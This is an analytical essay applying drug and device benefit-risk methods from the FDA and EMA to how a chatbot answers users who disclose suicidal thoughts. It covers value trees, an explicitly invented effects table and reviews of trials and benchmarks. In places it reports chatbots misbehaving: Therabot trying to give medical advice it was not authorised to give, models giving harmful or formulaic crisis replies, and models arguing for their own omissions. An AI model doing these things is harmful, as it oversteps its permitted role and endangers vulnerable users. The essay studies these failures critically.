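The FDA may accept more uncertainty and more risk when a drug treats a serious disease and patients have no good alternative. Delay does more harm to these patients, who may die or deteriorate while they wait for better evidence. When the disease is rare, a large trial may also be impossible, so the FDA sometimes accepts a smaller one. It still requires substantial evidence that the drug works.

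A crisis clearly counts as a serious condition. Unmet need varies from person to person, because some have a therapist or friend they would otherwise have called and others have nobody. A drug regulator could limit approval to patients for whom other treatments have failed. A chatbot cannot check in advance whether a user has other support, but it can ask, as it does under option B.

The argument about delay is weaker for a response policy than for a drug. If the developer postpones option B, its users still have the chatbot under its current policy. They lose the difference between the two policies, which could be large, small or negative.

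The argument about small trials does not hold for the largest companies, since ChatGPT alone may have more than a million users in crisis each week. The evidence is thin because nobody has collected it. A trial would still raise hard questions about consent, privacy and follow-up. But some chatbots already behave much like option A and others offer to keep talking, so randomly assigning users to A or B need not expose them to risks very different from those they face now.

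Under the FDA's rule for drugs, unmet need could not make up for the lack of substantial evidence that option B works. Options A and C would fail for the same reason. But the chatbot has to follow some policy in the meantime, so it makes little sense to require proof only for option B and adopt option A by default. The bottom row could therefore record that nobody has shown a favourable balance for any of the three options, that the case for B rests on indirect evidence from human counsellors, and that the developer should adopt B only provisionally, while it runs the comparison with A.

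### What the device guidances add

If the FDA regulated a chatbot, it would do so as a medical device. The law gives the agency more flexibility over clinical evidence for devices than for drugs. One reason, according to the FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019), is that how a device works and fails is generally easier to predict. Engineers can learn how a hip implant fails by bending it until it breaks, but a language model can give different replies to the same message, and nobody can list all the messages it will receive. In predictability, it is therefore more like a drug than an implant.

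The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) tells reviewers to consider the type, size, probability and duration of each benefit, and to treat a large benefit for a few patients differently from a small benefit for many. The distinction matters for option B, which might comfort many users slightly and save a few lives, because the same average improvement could come from either effect.

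For diagnostic devices, reviewers also count the harm from wrong results. Option B has a diagnostic part, because the model must recognise a disclosure before the policy applies. If it misses one, the user gets no referral and no questions about safety. If it mistakes fiction for a disclosure, a novelist gets a phone number they don't need. The first error is much worse, so the developer should set the model to respond to weak signs. The same setting would be a poor choice for a policy that sent police to the user's home.

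The FDA does not generally accept isolated case reports as evidence that a device is safe or effective, though it may use them to identify a device whose safety is in doubt. Public discussion of chatbots and suicide relies heavily on lawsuits and news reports about individuals. By the FDA's standard, these cases are a good reason to investigate, but neither they nor grateful users' stories are enough to estimate how often chatbots harm or help people.

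One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how much uncertainty the agency will accept. A company develops an implant for a severe chronic condition. In the trial, every participant receives the implant, but surgeons switch it on in only half. Patients have a 75% chance of substantial benefit and a 1% chance of dying from the surgery, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts beyond a year. The FDA would probably approve it, because all other treatments have failed these patients, most of them say they would take the risk, and specially trained surgeons can reduce the danger. The developer of option B has no trial, no specialist and no data on what risks people in crisis would accept. The developer could get that data fairly cheaply by asking people who have been suicidal in the past.

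The guidance on uncertainty also allows a company to collect some of its evidence after release if the data are likely to arrive on time. The FDA admits that companies often struggle to recruit patients for these studies, since patients can get the device without joining. The agency can withdraw approval if the company does not deliver the data. A developer that assesses its own response policy faces no such sanction, so its promise to gather evidence later should count for less.

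### The advisory committee of November 2025

The FDA came closest to this problem on 6 November 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's minutes, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the chair opened by saying that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. This excluded the chatbots that most people in crisis use.

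The committee worked from a hypothetical case, which the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) sets out. A doctor has diagnosed an adult with major depressive disorder. The patient is sometimes tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a device built on a language model that imitates conversation with a therapist, for the patient to use alone at home. The FDA then asked how the committee's view would change as the manufacturer removed the safeguards one by one:

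- People with a diagnosis of depression could buy the device without a prescription.
- The device would diagnose depression itself and treat it, with no clinician involved.
- It would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness, in people who had never seen a clinician about them.

Members saw benefits in the prescription device, such as earlier access to therapy in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient first and agree on a plan for what to do if symptoms worsened. They considered all three extensions significantly riskier, and the last one the riskiest. Diagnosis without a clinician requires the device to detect suicidality and rule out other illnesses, which the committee thought current AI systems could not do reliably. Members were more comfortable with treatment of mild symptoms than of moderate to severe depression. They wanted much stronger evidence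 for patients aged 21 or under.

The committee also doubted that waiting lists were suitable controls for trials of these devices. John Torous, a committee member, raised this with Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, because many of the studies it reviewed had used waiting lists or other inactive controls. Pearson agreed that the concern was valid, and said that digital tools helped most among people who were receiving no other care. Members asked for stronger comparators, trials that exclude as few patients as possible, and a count of the safety events that a device fails to detect. That count would also be useful for option B. The developer would learn little about the users it is most worried about from trials that exclude suicidal patients.

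Speakers from outside the committee disagreed about how strict the FDA should be. Nicholas Jacobson, who led development of a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth, warned against prescription-only rules because so many people already use unregulated models. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that devices for major depression should not be sold over the counter because of patterns of suicide risk and the dangers of self-medication. She also objected to the FDA's distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices, since vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings.

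A general-purpose chatbot that receives a disclosure has none of the safeguards in the committee's first scenario. No clinician has examined the user, and there may be no plan for an emergency. The main difference from the riskiest scenario is that the chatbot's maker does not claim that it diagnoses or treats anything. This may keep the product outside the FDA's rules, but it does not make the conversation safer.

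### What the FDA has done since

*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page run by the maker of a mental health app, found no generative AI product for mental health among the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. In July, the agency had cleared CT-155, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia that is not a conversational AI.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices of all kinds. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the paper drew hundreds of comments. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on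 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes rating risk on two scales. The first measures what the software does, from giving information, to directing the user to act, to acting by itself. The second measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Option B would probably rate as directing action, with severe consequences. Option C, which has no set referral, might rate lower on the first scale because it tells users to do less. That would be a strange result, because people in crisis can also be harmed when a chatbot fails to give advice, and a scheme designed around wrong outputs could overlook that harm.

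The FDA is also considering an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first pass standard tests of knowledge and safety, and the company would then confirm its performance with real patient messages, actors playing patients or a clinical study. The agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the 2019 guidance already allowed a version of this exchange, but that in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to make it. Covington adds that the paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices, so it is unclear whether any of this would apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

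### Where a chatbot is not like a drug

The FDA's framework assumes a product with a fixed use, a known dose, a label and a stable composition. A general-purpose chatbot has none of these, so its developer has to find a substitute for each.

A drug's indication is the condition and the patients it is for. The nearest equivalent for a response policy is the event that triggers it and the users it covers. For option B, this would be any disclosure by an adult. The definition should also cover people who trigger the policy by mistake. The FDA set a precedent for this with opioids, where it counts harm to people who were never prescribed the drug but can get hold of it.

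It is harder to find an equivalent for dose. The developer can record how many messages a user exchanges after a disclosure and on how many days they return, and could limit either. But users choose their own dose, and those in the worst state may talk the longest. If long conversations are associated with bad outcomes, the developer can't tell from its records which caused the other. Drug companies avoid this problem by assigning doses at random, and the developer could similarly randomize when the model suggests a break or a call to a friend.

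A doctor uses a drug's label to decide whether the drug suits the patient. A chatbot's user may see a warning at sign-up and forget it long before a crisis, and Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. The developer should therefore build the restrictions into the model's behaviour, where it can test them, and publish the policy so that clinicians and families know what to expect. These restrictions still depend on the model following them, as a label's depend on people, and models sometimes break rules they were trained to follow.

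The last difference is that the product keeps changing. A tablet made next year will contain the same compound, but a company can alter a chatbot's model, instructions, filters or memory at any time, and an app builder may not control the model. According to Covington, the FDA took the view in its August paper that a manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. For option B, the developer should tie its completed table to one exact combination of model, instructions and filters, and state in advance which changes would require a new assessment.

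## Listing the effects: the value tree and the effects table

The FDA's framework has a row for benefits and a row for risks, but reviewers choose which effects go in them, and that choice can settle the result early. In the invented example, option A will look safe if the developer ignores the harm of being turned away, and option C will look better than it is if the developer ignores dependence on the chatbot. European assessors use two tools to set out the choice so that others can criticise it. A value tree is a branching diagram of all the benefits and harms that count in the decision, and an effects table gives each one a row.

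### Building the tree

IMI-PROTECT's *Planning* draws on eight case studies of medicines. Each team began by listing every benefit and harm that might matter. One team took its list from regulatory documents, another searched the literature for trials, and a third brainstormed. They then pruned the tree by removing effects that could not change the balance between benefits and harms. *Planning* recommends recording the reason for each removal. Assessors should keep an effect they are unsure about, since they can delete it once they have shown that it makes no difference. Several teams needed more time than they had expected, and the team working on the weight-loss drug rimonabant struggled to agree on which outcomes to include.

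A chatbot developer has no earlier trials to search for side effects. It could read complaints, court filings and samples of conversations, and it could ask clinicians. People who have been suicidal themselves may be the best source, because they can name harms that leave no trace in a log. A first tree for the choice between options A, B and C might look like this:

- Benefits for the user
  - Speaks to a clinician or crisis counsellor
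  - Tells a friend or relative
  - Feels meaningful relief from distress
  - Uses a coping exercise
- Harms from too much engagement
  - Relies on the chatbot in place of people
  - Receives dangerous information
- Harms from too much caution
  - Feels dismissed
  - Stops disclosing suicidal thoughts
  - Has an unwanted police visit or hospital stay after following a referral
- Suicidal behaviour, which any option could make more or less likely
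  - Survives an attempt
  - Dies by suicide
- Effects on other people
  - Relatives and friends grieve after a death
  - Crisis lines take extra calls, and other callers wait longer
  - Novelists and others lose the model's help when it mistakes their words for a disclosure

A developer could easily forget the third branch, because a person whom the chatbot turns away usually closes the window, whereas a dangerous reply stays in the log and may end up in court.

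How much the last branch matters depends on who is deciding. IMI-PROTECT gives the example of vaccines, where protecting the wider population always matters to a public health authority but may matter less to someone deciding whether to get vaccinated. Similarly, a government would care about waiting times on crisis lines, but a suicidal user has no reason to.

Some effects can be good or bad depending on the person. A drop in blood pressure helps one patient and endangers another, and a talk with a relative could save one user and expose another to an abusive parent. The developer has to specify which cases count as benefits before it collects any data.

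### Pruning the tree

Fourteen effects are too many to weigh at once. In the invented example, the developer keeps five: speaking to a clinician or counsellor, relief, feeling dismissed, relying on the chatbot instead of people, and death by suicide. It records why it dropped the other nine.

| Dropped effect | Reason |
|---|---|
| Tells a friend or relative | Overlaps with relying on the chatbot in place of people |
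| Uses a coping exercise | Matters mainly because it relieves distress, which has its own row |
| Receives dangerous information | Matters because it can lead to attempts and deaths; the developer tests for it separately |
| Stops disclosing | Largely follows from feeling dismissed |
| Unwanted police visit or hospital stay | Probably rare, because none of the options alerts anyone |
| Survives an attempt | Left out only to keep the example short |
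| Grief of relatives and friends | Follows from deaths; the developer can give each death more weight instead |
| Extra calls to crisis lines | Probably few, and nobody has data |
| Lost help for novelists and others | Minor for each person |

The record lets critics see problems that the finished table would hide. Two of the dropped effects, novelists losing help and users ceasing to disclose, count mainly against option A, so dropping them may make A look better than it is. Leaving out non-fatal attempts probably does the same for option C, if attempts rise and fall with deaths. A real assessment should restore them, since they are serious in themselves and far more common than deaths. The team that studied natalizumab also worried that cutting more from one side of the tree than from the other would bias the numbers later.

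*Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?* found that the EMA's published reports listed a drug's favourable and unfavourable effects, but not all the effects that assessors had considered or the reasons for including or excluding them. Readers could check the listed effects but couldn't tell whether an important one was missing.

### Counting the same thing twice

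Double counting is one of the most common faults in real effects tables, according to *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (Kouroumalis, 2017). A table for an arthritis drug had one row for patients in sustained remission (28.9% on the drug against 15.0% on the comparator) and another for patients with sustained low disease activity (43.8% against 28.6%). Everyone in the first row is also in the second. The drug's advantage in the second row is 15.2 percentage points, but 13.9 of those points come from patients in remission, so the row adds only 1.3 points of new benefit. Another table listed survival as a benefit of a cancer drug and deaths as a harm, although fewer patients had died on the drug than on the comparator.

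Overlap between two effects is harder to spot when one causes the other. Speaking to a counsellor may prevent a suicide. If assessors value the conversation only because it prevents suicides, a table with one row for conversations and another for suicides prevented will count those lives twice. IMI-PROTECT recommends including only one of two effects when one stands in for the other. The developer can keep both rows if it values the conversation for other reasons, such as treatment for depression, but it must tell the people who set the weights to ignore any lives saved when they weight the conversation.

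If the developer later combines the rows into a weighted score, the effects should also meet a condition called preference independence, which means that assessors prefer more of a good effect to less of it, whatever the other rows show. Relief from distress could fail this test. An assessor might welcome relief in a user who also sees friends, but regard the same relief as a bad sign in a user who has stopped seeing them. If so, the developer needs to define relief and contact with friends together, because a simple weighted sum would treat the relief as equally good in both cases.

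### What the model did and what happened to the person

A process measure records what the model did, such as showing a hotline number, while an outcome is what happened to the person, such as reaching help. The two can differ greatly. All the scripted conversations in Nepal and colleagues' study contained a referral, but none of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' study reported contacting a helpline afterwards.

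If the developer listed "hotline number shown" as a benefit, options A and B would both score 100%, because both include a referral by definition. Similarly, researchers in a drug trial record how many tablets patients took, but they don't count each tablet as a benefit.

Assessors sometimes have to use a stand-in because they can't get data on the effect itself. IMI-PROTECT describes a team that wants to know how often a drug causes a particular type of heart attack but can find only a figure for all cardiovascular events. The team may use that figure if the value tree contains no other cardiovascular risk. Similarly, a developer that can't survey its users could count how many tap a button to call a crisis line. It should label the row as a stand-in, since some users will hang up before anyone answers.

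### Listing only what is easy to measure

Clinical trials have traditionally focused on objective outcomes and laboratory values, as *Results on patient-reported outcomes are underreported in summaries of product characteristics* notes, though they increasingly include patients' own reports of how they feel. Chatbot companies face a stronger temptation to list only what is easy to measure, because their logs don't show what happens after the conversation ends. If the developer listed only the effects it could measure fully from its logs, it would have to drop all five rows of its effects table.

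IMI-PROTECT recommends, as a general principle, including effects that could change the balance and for which a reasonable amount of evidence exists. This works for a drug that has been through trials, but for a response policy the second condition would exclude nearly everything important. The developer should therefore apply only the first condition and leave cells empty where it has no data. The empty cells will show which studies it needs to run. The EMA project team set a precedent for including effects that fail the second condition. Its table for the lupus drug belimumab has a row for the drug's potential to cause tumours and certain serious infections, which the team filled in by judgement.

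Drug companies sometimes have to choose between options before they have the data. For projects with little early data, *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products* suggests weighting the branches of the value tree first and completing the effects table later. A developer could do the same, and would at least learn which missing figures matter most to its decision.

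### Reading an effects table

The EMA project team illustrated the effects table with vandetanib, a drug for inoperable thyroid cancer. The table below is a simplified version of the team's example.

| Effect | Best | Worst | Placebo | Vandetanib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer progression or death (hazard ratio) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Median time to progression or death (months) | 60 | 0 | 19.3 | 30.5 |
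| Tumours shrank by at least 30% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 45% |
| Severe diarrhoea | 0% | 100% | 2.0% | 10.8% |
| Severe QT-related events | 0% | 100% | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| Severe infections | 0% | 100% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The hazard ratio of 0.46 means that, at any given time, patients on vandetanib were progressing or dying at 46% of the rate in the placebo group. Drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat, too much can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. For every 100 patients treated, about 12 more had a severe QT-related event than on placebo, and about 9 more had severe diarrhoea.

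The original table has a column that defines each effect precisely enough for a non-specialist to understand. "Severe diarrhoea", for example, includes an increase of at least seven stools a day. Definitions matter just as much for chatbots, because "reached help" could mean anything from opening a web page to starting treatment.

The "best" and "worst" columns give the range of values that assessors could realistically expect. The project team compares this to a household thermometer, which covers only a limited range so that people can see a meaningful change. A three-point rise may matter on a 10-point scale but hardly matter on a 100-point one. Assessors also need the range if they later weight the effects, because they will compare how important it is to move from one end of each scale to the other.

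A final column lists the remaining uncertainties. For vandetanib, very few patients had tumours that definitely lacked a mutation in the RET gene, so the benefit for such patients was unclear. The trial had also followed patients for only a short time relative to how long they would need the drug, and more of them might develop serious heart problems later. A later version of the table, reproduced in *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products*, includes a comment that the trial had shown a consistent effect on progression but not on overall survival, perhaps because it was too early to tell. Without that comment, a reader could easily assume that the trial had shown the drug prolongs life.

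The example's first two rows express the same delay in two ways, as a ratio and in months. Giving both helps readers, who can't work out the months from the ratio, but an assessor who scored both rows would count the delay twice.

### How European assessors use the table

The EMA tested the table between January 2013 and May 2014 and asked users to rate it on a scale from −2 to 2. According to Kouroumalis, they gave it 1.1 for improving clarity but only 0.4 for avoiding oversimplification. Some complained that it added work or that individual assessors could pick whichever trials and side effects they liked. Others feared that readers would look at the table and miss the rest of the evidence.

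The current template in EMA's *CHMP assessment report* (2025) limits the effects table to fewer than ten effects, and ideally fewer than seven. One assessor fills in the table, a second separately lists the effects they think matter, and the two then agree on a single version. A developer could copy this process with little effort by asking an outside clinician and someone who has been suicidal to write their own lists before they see the company's.

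The EMA tries to keep value judgements out of the table. Kouroumalis (2019) explained in *Benefit/risk assessment of medicinal products* that the table does not state how important the effects are relative to one another because assessors discuss that afterwards in the text. But assessors using the 2025 template are instructed to put the rows in order of importance, so the table now shows part of that judgement without the reasons for it.

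Assessors are less consistent about uncertainty. In *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*, Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues examined the EMA's reports on 64 approved cancer drugs and found 263 uncertainties. Assessors had described them without any common structure. Some wrote what was missing from the data, some what they therefore didn't know, and others only that the company should do more research. Too little information was the underlying problem in 75% of cases, and unreliable information in 19%. About 65% of the uncertainties arose from choices about how to develop the drug or design its trials, so companies could in theory have prevented them. The reports date from 2011 to 2017, before the current template, and the results may not hold for other types of drug.

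Zafiropoulos and colleagues propose that assessors describe each uncertainty by its cause, the knowledge it affects, the type of doubt and the strategy for dealing with it. Instead of writing "we are unsure whether users reach help", a chatbot developer could write that its log ends with the conversation (cause), so it does not know how many users speak to a counsellor (affected knowledge). The developer would add that it has too little information (type) and will survey users who agree to later contact (strategy). A critic would then have something to check in a year's time.

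The EMA has also tested having companies write the factual sections of assessment reports, in a pilot covering 11 drug applications. EMA's *Revamp pilot report* (2026) says that assessors had to remove promotional language and that most felt the companies' text had saved them no time, though all found the ready-made tables useful. These were tables of study data, not effects tables, but the result suggests that it would be sensible for the developer to supply the numbers and someone independent to write the comments. At present, a developer that assesses its own response policy has no outside assessor to remove promotional language.

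### The table for the invented example

The next table covers adults in the 30 days after they disclose suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. All the figures were invented to make the options conflict, and they are not estimates of how any real model performs.

| Effect (invented figures) | Worst to best | A | B | C | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached human help: spoke to a clinician or crisis counsellor about the suicidal thoughts | 0 to 30% | 12% | 15% | 6% | People who reached help may be likelier to answer the survey |
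| Meaningful relief of distress: at least 3 points lower on a 10-point scale | 0 to 60% | 15% | 36% | 42% | The relief may not last |
| Felt dismissed: reports that the chatbot turned them away or did not listen | 40 to 0% | 30% | 8% | 4% | People who felt dismissed may ignore the survey |
| Chatbot replaced human contact: confides in friends or relatives less than before | 20 to 0% | 2% | 8% | 16% | The change may take longer than 30 days to appear |
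| Suicide deaths per 100,000 | 50 to 0 | 20 | 25 | 45 | Deaths are rare, and the developer would not learn of most of them |

The figures in the first row depend heavily on what counts as human help. In the earlier invented comparison, 30% of users under option B told someone about their suicidal thoughts within a week. Here only 15% reach human help within a month, because talking to a friend or relative no longer counts.

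All five rows use the same 30 days, but different rows can cover different periods. In one IMI-PROTECT case study, assessors weighed the benefits of the psoriasis drug efalizumab over 12 weeks against the risk of a brain infection over three years. The developer could likewise track the loss of human contact for a year, as long as it stated the period for each row.

Percentages and deaths per 100,000 are easier to compare when both are converted to numbers of people. If 100,000 people disclosed suicidal thoughts, then under option B 3,000 more would reach human help than under option A, 21,000 more would feel relief and 22,000 fewer would feel dismissed. But the chatbot would replace human contact for 6,000 more people, and five more would die. Under option C, another 6,000 would feel relief and 4,000 fewer would feel dismissed than under B, but 9,000 fewer would reach human help, 8,000 more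 would lose human contact and 20 more would die. No option is best on every row, so the table alone is not enough to choose between them.

### The BRAT framework

Some assessors would stop at this point on purpose. The Benefit-Risk Action Team (BRAT) framework, which people in the drug industry developed, has six steps:

1. Define the decision and its context.
2. Identify the benefits and harms.
3. Find and extract the data.
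4. Adapt the framework to what the data show.
5. Assess how important each outcome is.
6. Display and interpret the main results.

BRAT's steps resemble the first half of PrOACT-URL, but BRAT deliberately keeps the results for each effect separate instead of combining them into an overall score. Assessors make the final judgement outside the framework or with additional tools. BRAT comes with a spreadsheet that draws the summary table and a chart, and one of IMI-PROTECT's teams found BRAT easier for beginners than PrOACT-URL. The spreadsheet works best when each effect is given as the share of people who experience an event, and all five rows of the invented table can take that form.

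In *Recommendations for the methodology and visualisation techniques*, Hughes, Waddingham and colleagues suggest adding a quantitative model for harder problems, as the EMA's project team does. One such problem was efalizumab, where the result depended on how much benefit justified the risk of a brain infection. The BRAT framework did not address this, so the team assessing the drug had to add a separate measure to compare benefit and risk. The invented example has the same difficulty, because somebody must decide whether relief for 21,000 people, along with the other gains from option B, justifies five more deaths.

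## What the evidence shows about benefits and harms

To replace the invented figures in the effects table with real ones, a developer could draw on randomised trials, tests with simulated users, records of real conversations, users' own accounts and lawsuits, all of which have multiplied since 2025. The table has to show what happens to people in crisis under options A, B and C, but the trials mostly concern people who are not in crisis, and the tests measure only what chatbots write.

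### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known randomised trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Symptoms fell more among participants given Therabot than among those on a waiting list, according to *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025). Researchers assigned participants to the two groups by chance, so the difference is probably due to Therabot.

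Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that among Therabot's users, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These figures probably overstate the chatbot's effect, because people on waiting lists often improve too. If depressive symptoms on the waiting list had fallen by 20%, for example, Therabot would account for about 31 of the 51 percentage points.

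Staff also monitored the participants. According to *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post from a company that promotes therapist-led chatbots, staff stepped in 15 times because of suicidal thoughts and corrected Therabot 13 times when it tried to give medical advice it wasn't authorised to give. So the trial tested a chatbot with human supervision, which general-purpose chatbots don't have. The Dartmouth researchers warn that generative chatbots can become dangerous to people in crisis without a clinician's oversight.

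A trial published in April 2026 used a more demanding comparator, in-person group therapy. University students in psychological distress either attended the therapy or used a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks. The platform's users ended with lower anxiety scores than those in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, describes the improvements as modest and self-reported, with no serious adverse effects. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* reports that the investigators thought the chatbot was probably best suited to early intervention or use alongside other care.

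Students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot used it more and improved more, according to *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026). The bond may have helped them, or they may have grown fonder of the chatbot because they were already improving. A strong bond could also be an early form of the dependence that the fourth row of the effects table is meant to record. Engagement is also ambiguous. The company blog post describes a trial in which 540 people used either a chatbot called Limbic Care or digital workbooks, and the chatbot's users kept going 3.8 times as long. Longer use is good if they were learning to manage anxiety, but less so if they were losing touch with friends.

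Many trials exclude the people this assessment is about. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a two-week trial in which 160 adults used either a generative version of the chatbot Woebot or one that followed fixed rules. The trial excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. A meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, excluded everyone at risk of suicide. Researchers have ethical reasons for these exclusions, but the FDA's advisory committee wanted trials to exclude as few patients as possible.

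Few trials include general-purpose chatbots. In one that does, a pilot titled *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. The developer in the invented example needs this kind of comparison, but groups of about 60 people are too small to reveal uncommon harms.

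Some studies have no control group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety and used a chatbot built for mental health. Within 10 weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, both large changes. Yet the researchers classed 57.2% of the participants as not responding. As with the callers to crisis lines, some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Loneliness and social interaction also improved, which makes this one of the few studies that bear on whether chatbots replace human contact.

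### Studies that included people with suicidal thoughts

Researchers need to plan for emergencies even when they study ordinary wellness chatbots. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated safety alert, though none met the criteria for a call from staff.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) gave a chatbot called Sona to two groups of American adults, 1,274 people in all. At the start, every participant answered a questionnaire item on how often they had thought that they would be better off dead or had thought of hurting themselves. In the first group, 13% reported such thoughts. In the second, which was limited to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5% did.

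A clinician then tried to contact each of these people, on average within 12 minutes. For the second group, the researchers also used software that searched conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. Clinicians reached only 31% of the people flagged in the first group and 42% in the second. Of the 56 people in the first group they could not reach, two acknowledged a follow-up email, but 48 talked to the chatbot again. They may have done so because they had joined a study of it. Still, a developer that arranges a transfer to a human should not assume that most users will accept it, even when it comes quickly.

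A month later, 67 of the 130 people who had reported suicidal thoughts at the start and answered again no longer reported any. Another 84 people didn't answer, and there was no control group to show how many would have improved without Sona or the calls. Most of the people clinicians reached also seem to have been in less danger than the word "crisis" suggests. In the second group, only one of 71 completed screenings found someone currently thinking of killing themselves. Nearly two-thirds of the people reached in the two groups were already receiving mental health support, so the results may not hold for people without other help.

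The questionnaire produced 234 of the second group's 284 alerts, and conversations produced the other 50. The questionnaire also picks up mild and passing thoughts, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that many people with suicidal thoughts never mention them to the chatbot, and a response policy that waits for a disclosure can't help those people.

The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* found 11 studies of chatbots and suicide, only one of them a completed randomised trial. This pilot tested Jaspr Health, a tool designed for emergency departments, and found that it improved the delivery of evidence-based care. The review also describes the chatbot in *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2025) as highly effective, but that judgement is based on ratings of qualities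 such as the interface, emotional support and privacy, not on a count of suicide attempts.

In a pilot led by Ohio State University, adolescents with suicidal thoughts used short, structured chats to plan coping strategies and list people to contact, according to ReachMD's *Chat-based Crisis Response Planning Shows Promise for Preventing Teen Suicide* (2026). These chats are very different from an open conversation with a language model. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people with suicidal thoughts to a generative chatbot, let alone to different response policies.

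### Tests with written and simulated users

Simulated conversations put no user at risk, so researchers can run thousands of them. The simplest tests use single messages. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) started with 239,000 messages from 12 public datasets, chose 2,046 that covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm and four other kinds of crisis, and sent them to five models. Another language model rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The researchers had compared this model's ratings with experts' ratings.

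GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek v3.2 gave very few harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave noticeably more. All five handled indirect signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies. A test with single messages can't show how a model responds when the user hesitates or refuses help.

In persona-based tests, a second language model plays the user. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) provides 100 personas, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. It recommends two conversations of up to 30 turns between each persona and the chatbot. A grading model rates whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. The grading model's ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings about as closely as the clinicians' ratings agreed with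 one another. Most of the paper's authors work for Spring Health, a mental health company.

The simulated users could leave when they expected nothing more from the chatbot, and many did so in apparent frustration. These exits are a language model's guess at how a person would react. Only real users could confirm that guess, so the exits don't yet belong in the "felt dismissed" row. Belli and colleagues designed the test to measure safety, not effectiveness, and it doesn't cover anything outside the text, such as a pop-up with a crisis number.

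*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME in October, reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. The article appears to describe DistressBench, by Rein and colleagues, whose detailed results are milder than the headline. In the sampled cases where a model recognised the crisis but missed a step towards help, it still named a crisis line or an emergency service 77% of the time.

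A model's score on DistressBench is the share of clinicians' criteria that its replies meet, weighted by importance. The best of the 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Scores were almost the same whether the user was planning self-harm or already acting on the plan.

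Some of the differences between models' scores may reflect the test's design more than the quality of care. Longer replies tended to score higher. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, more than twice the typical model's, and someone in acute distress may not read that much. When the researchers adjusted for length, this model dropped from first place to seventh. The researchers also asked models to choose between their own reply and one that met a criterion their own had missed. The models mostly chose their own, and some of the reasons they gave were arguments for the omission. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the models or the clinicians' criteria were right.

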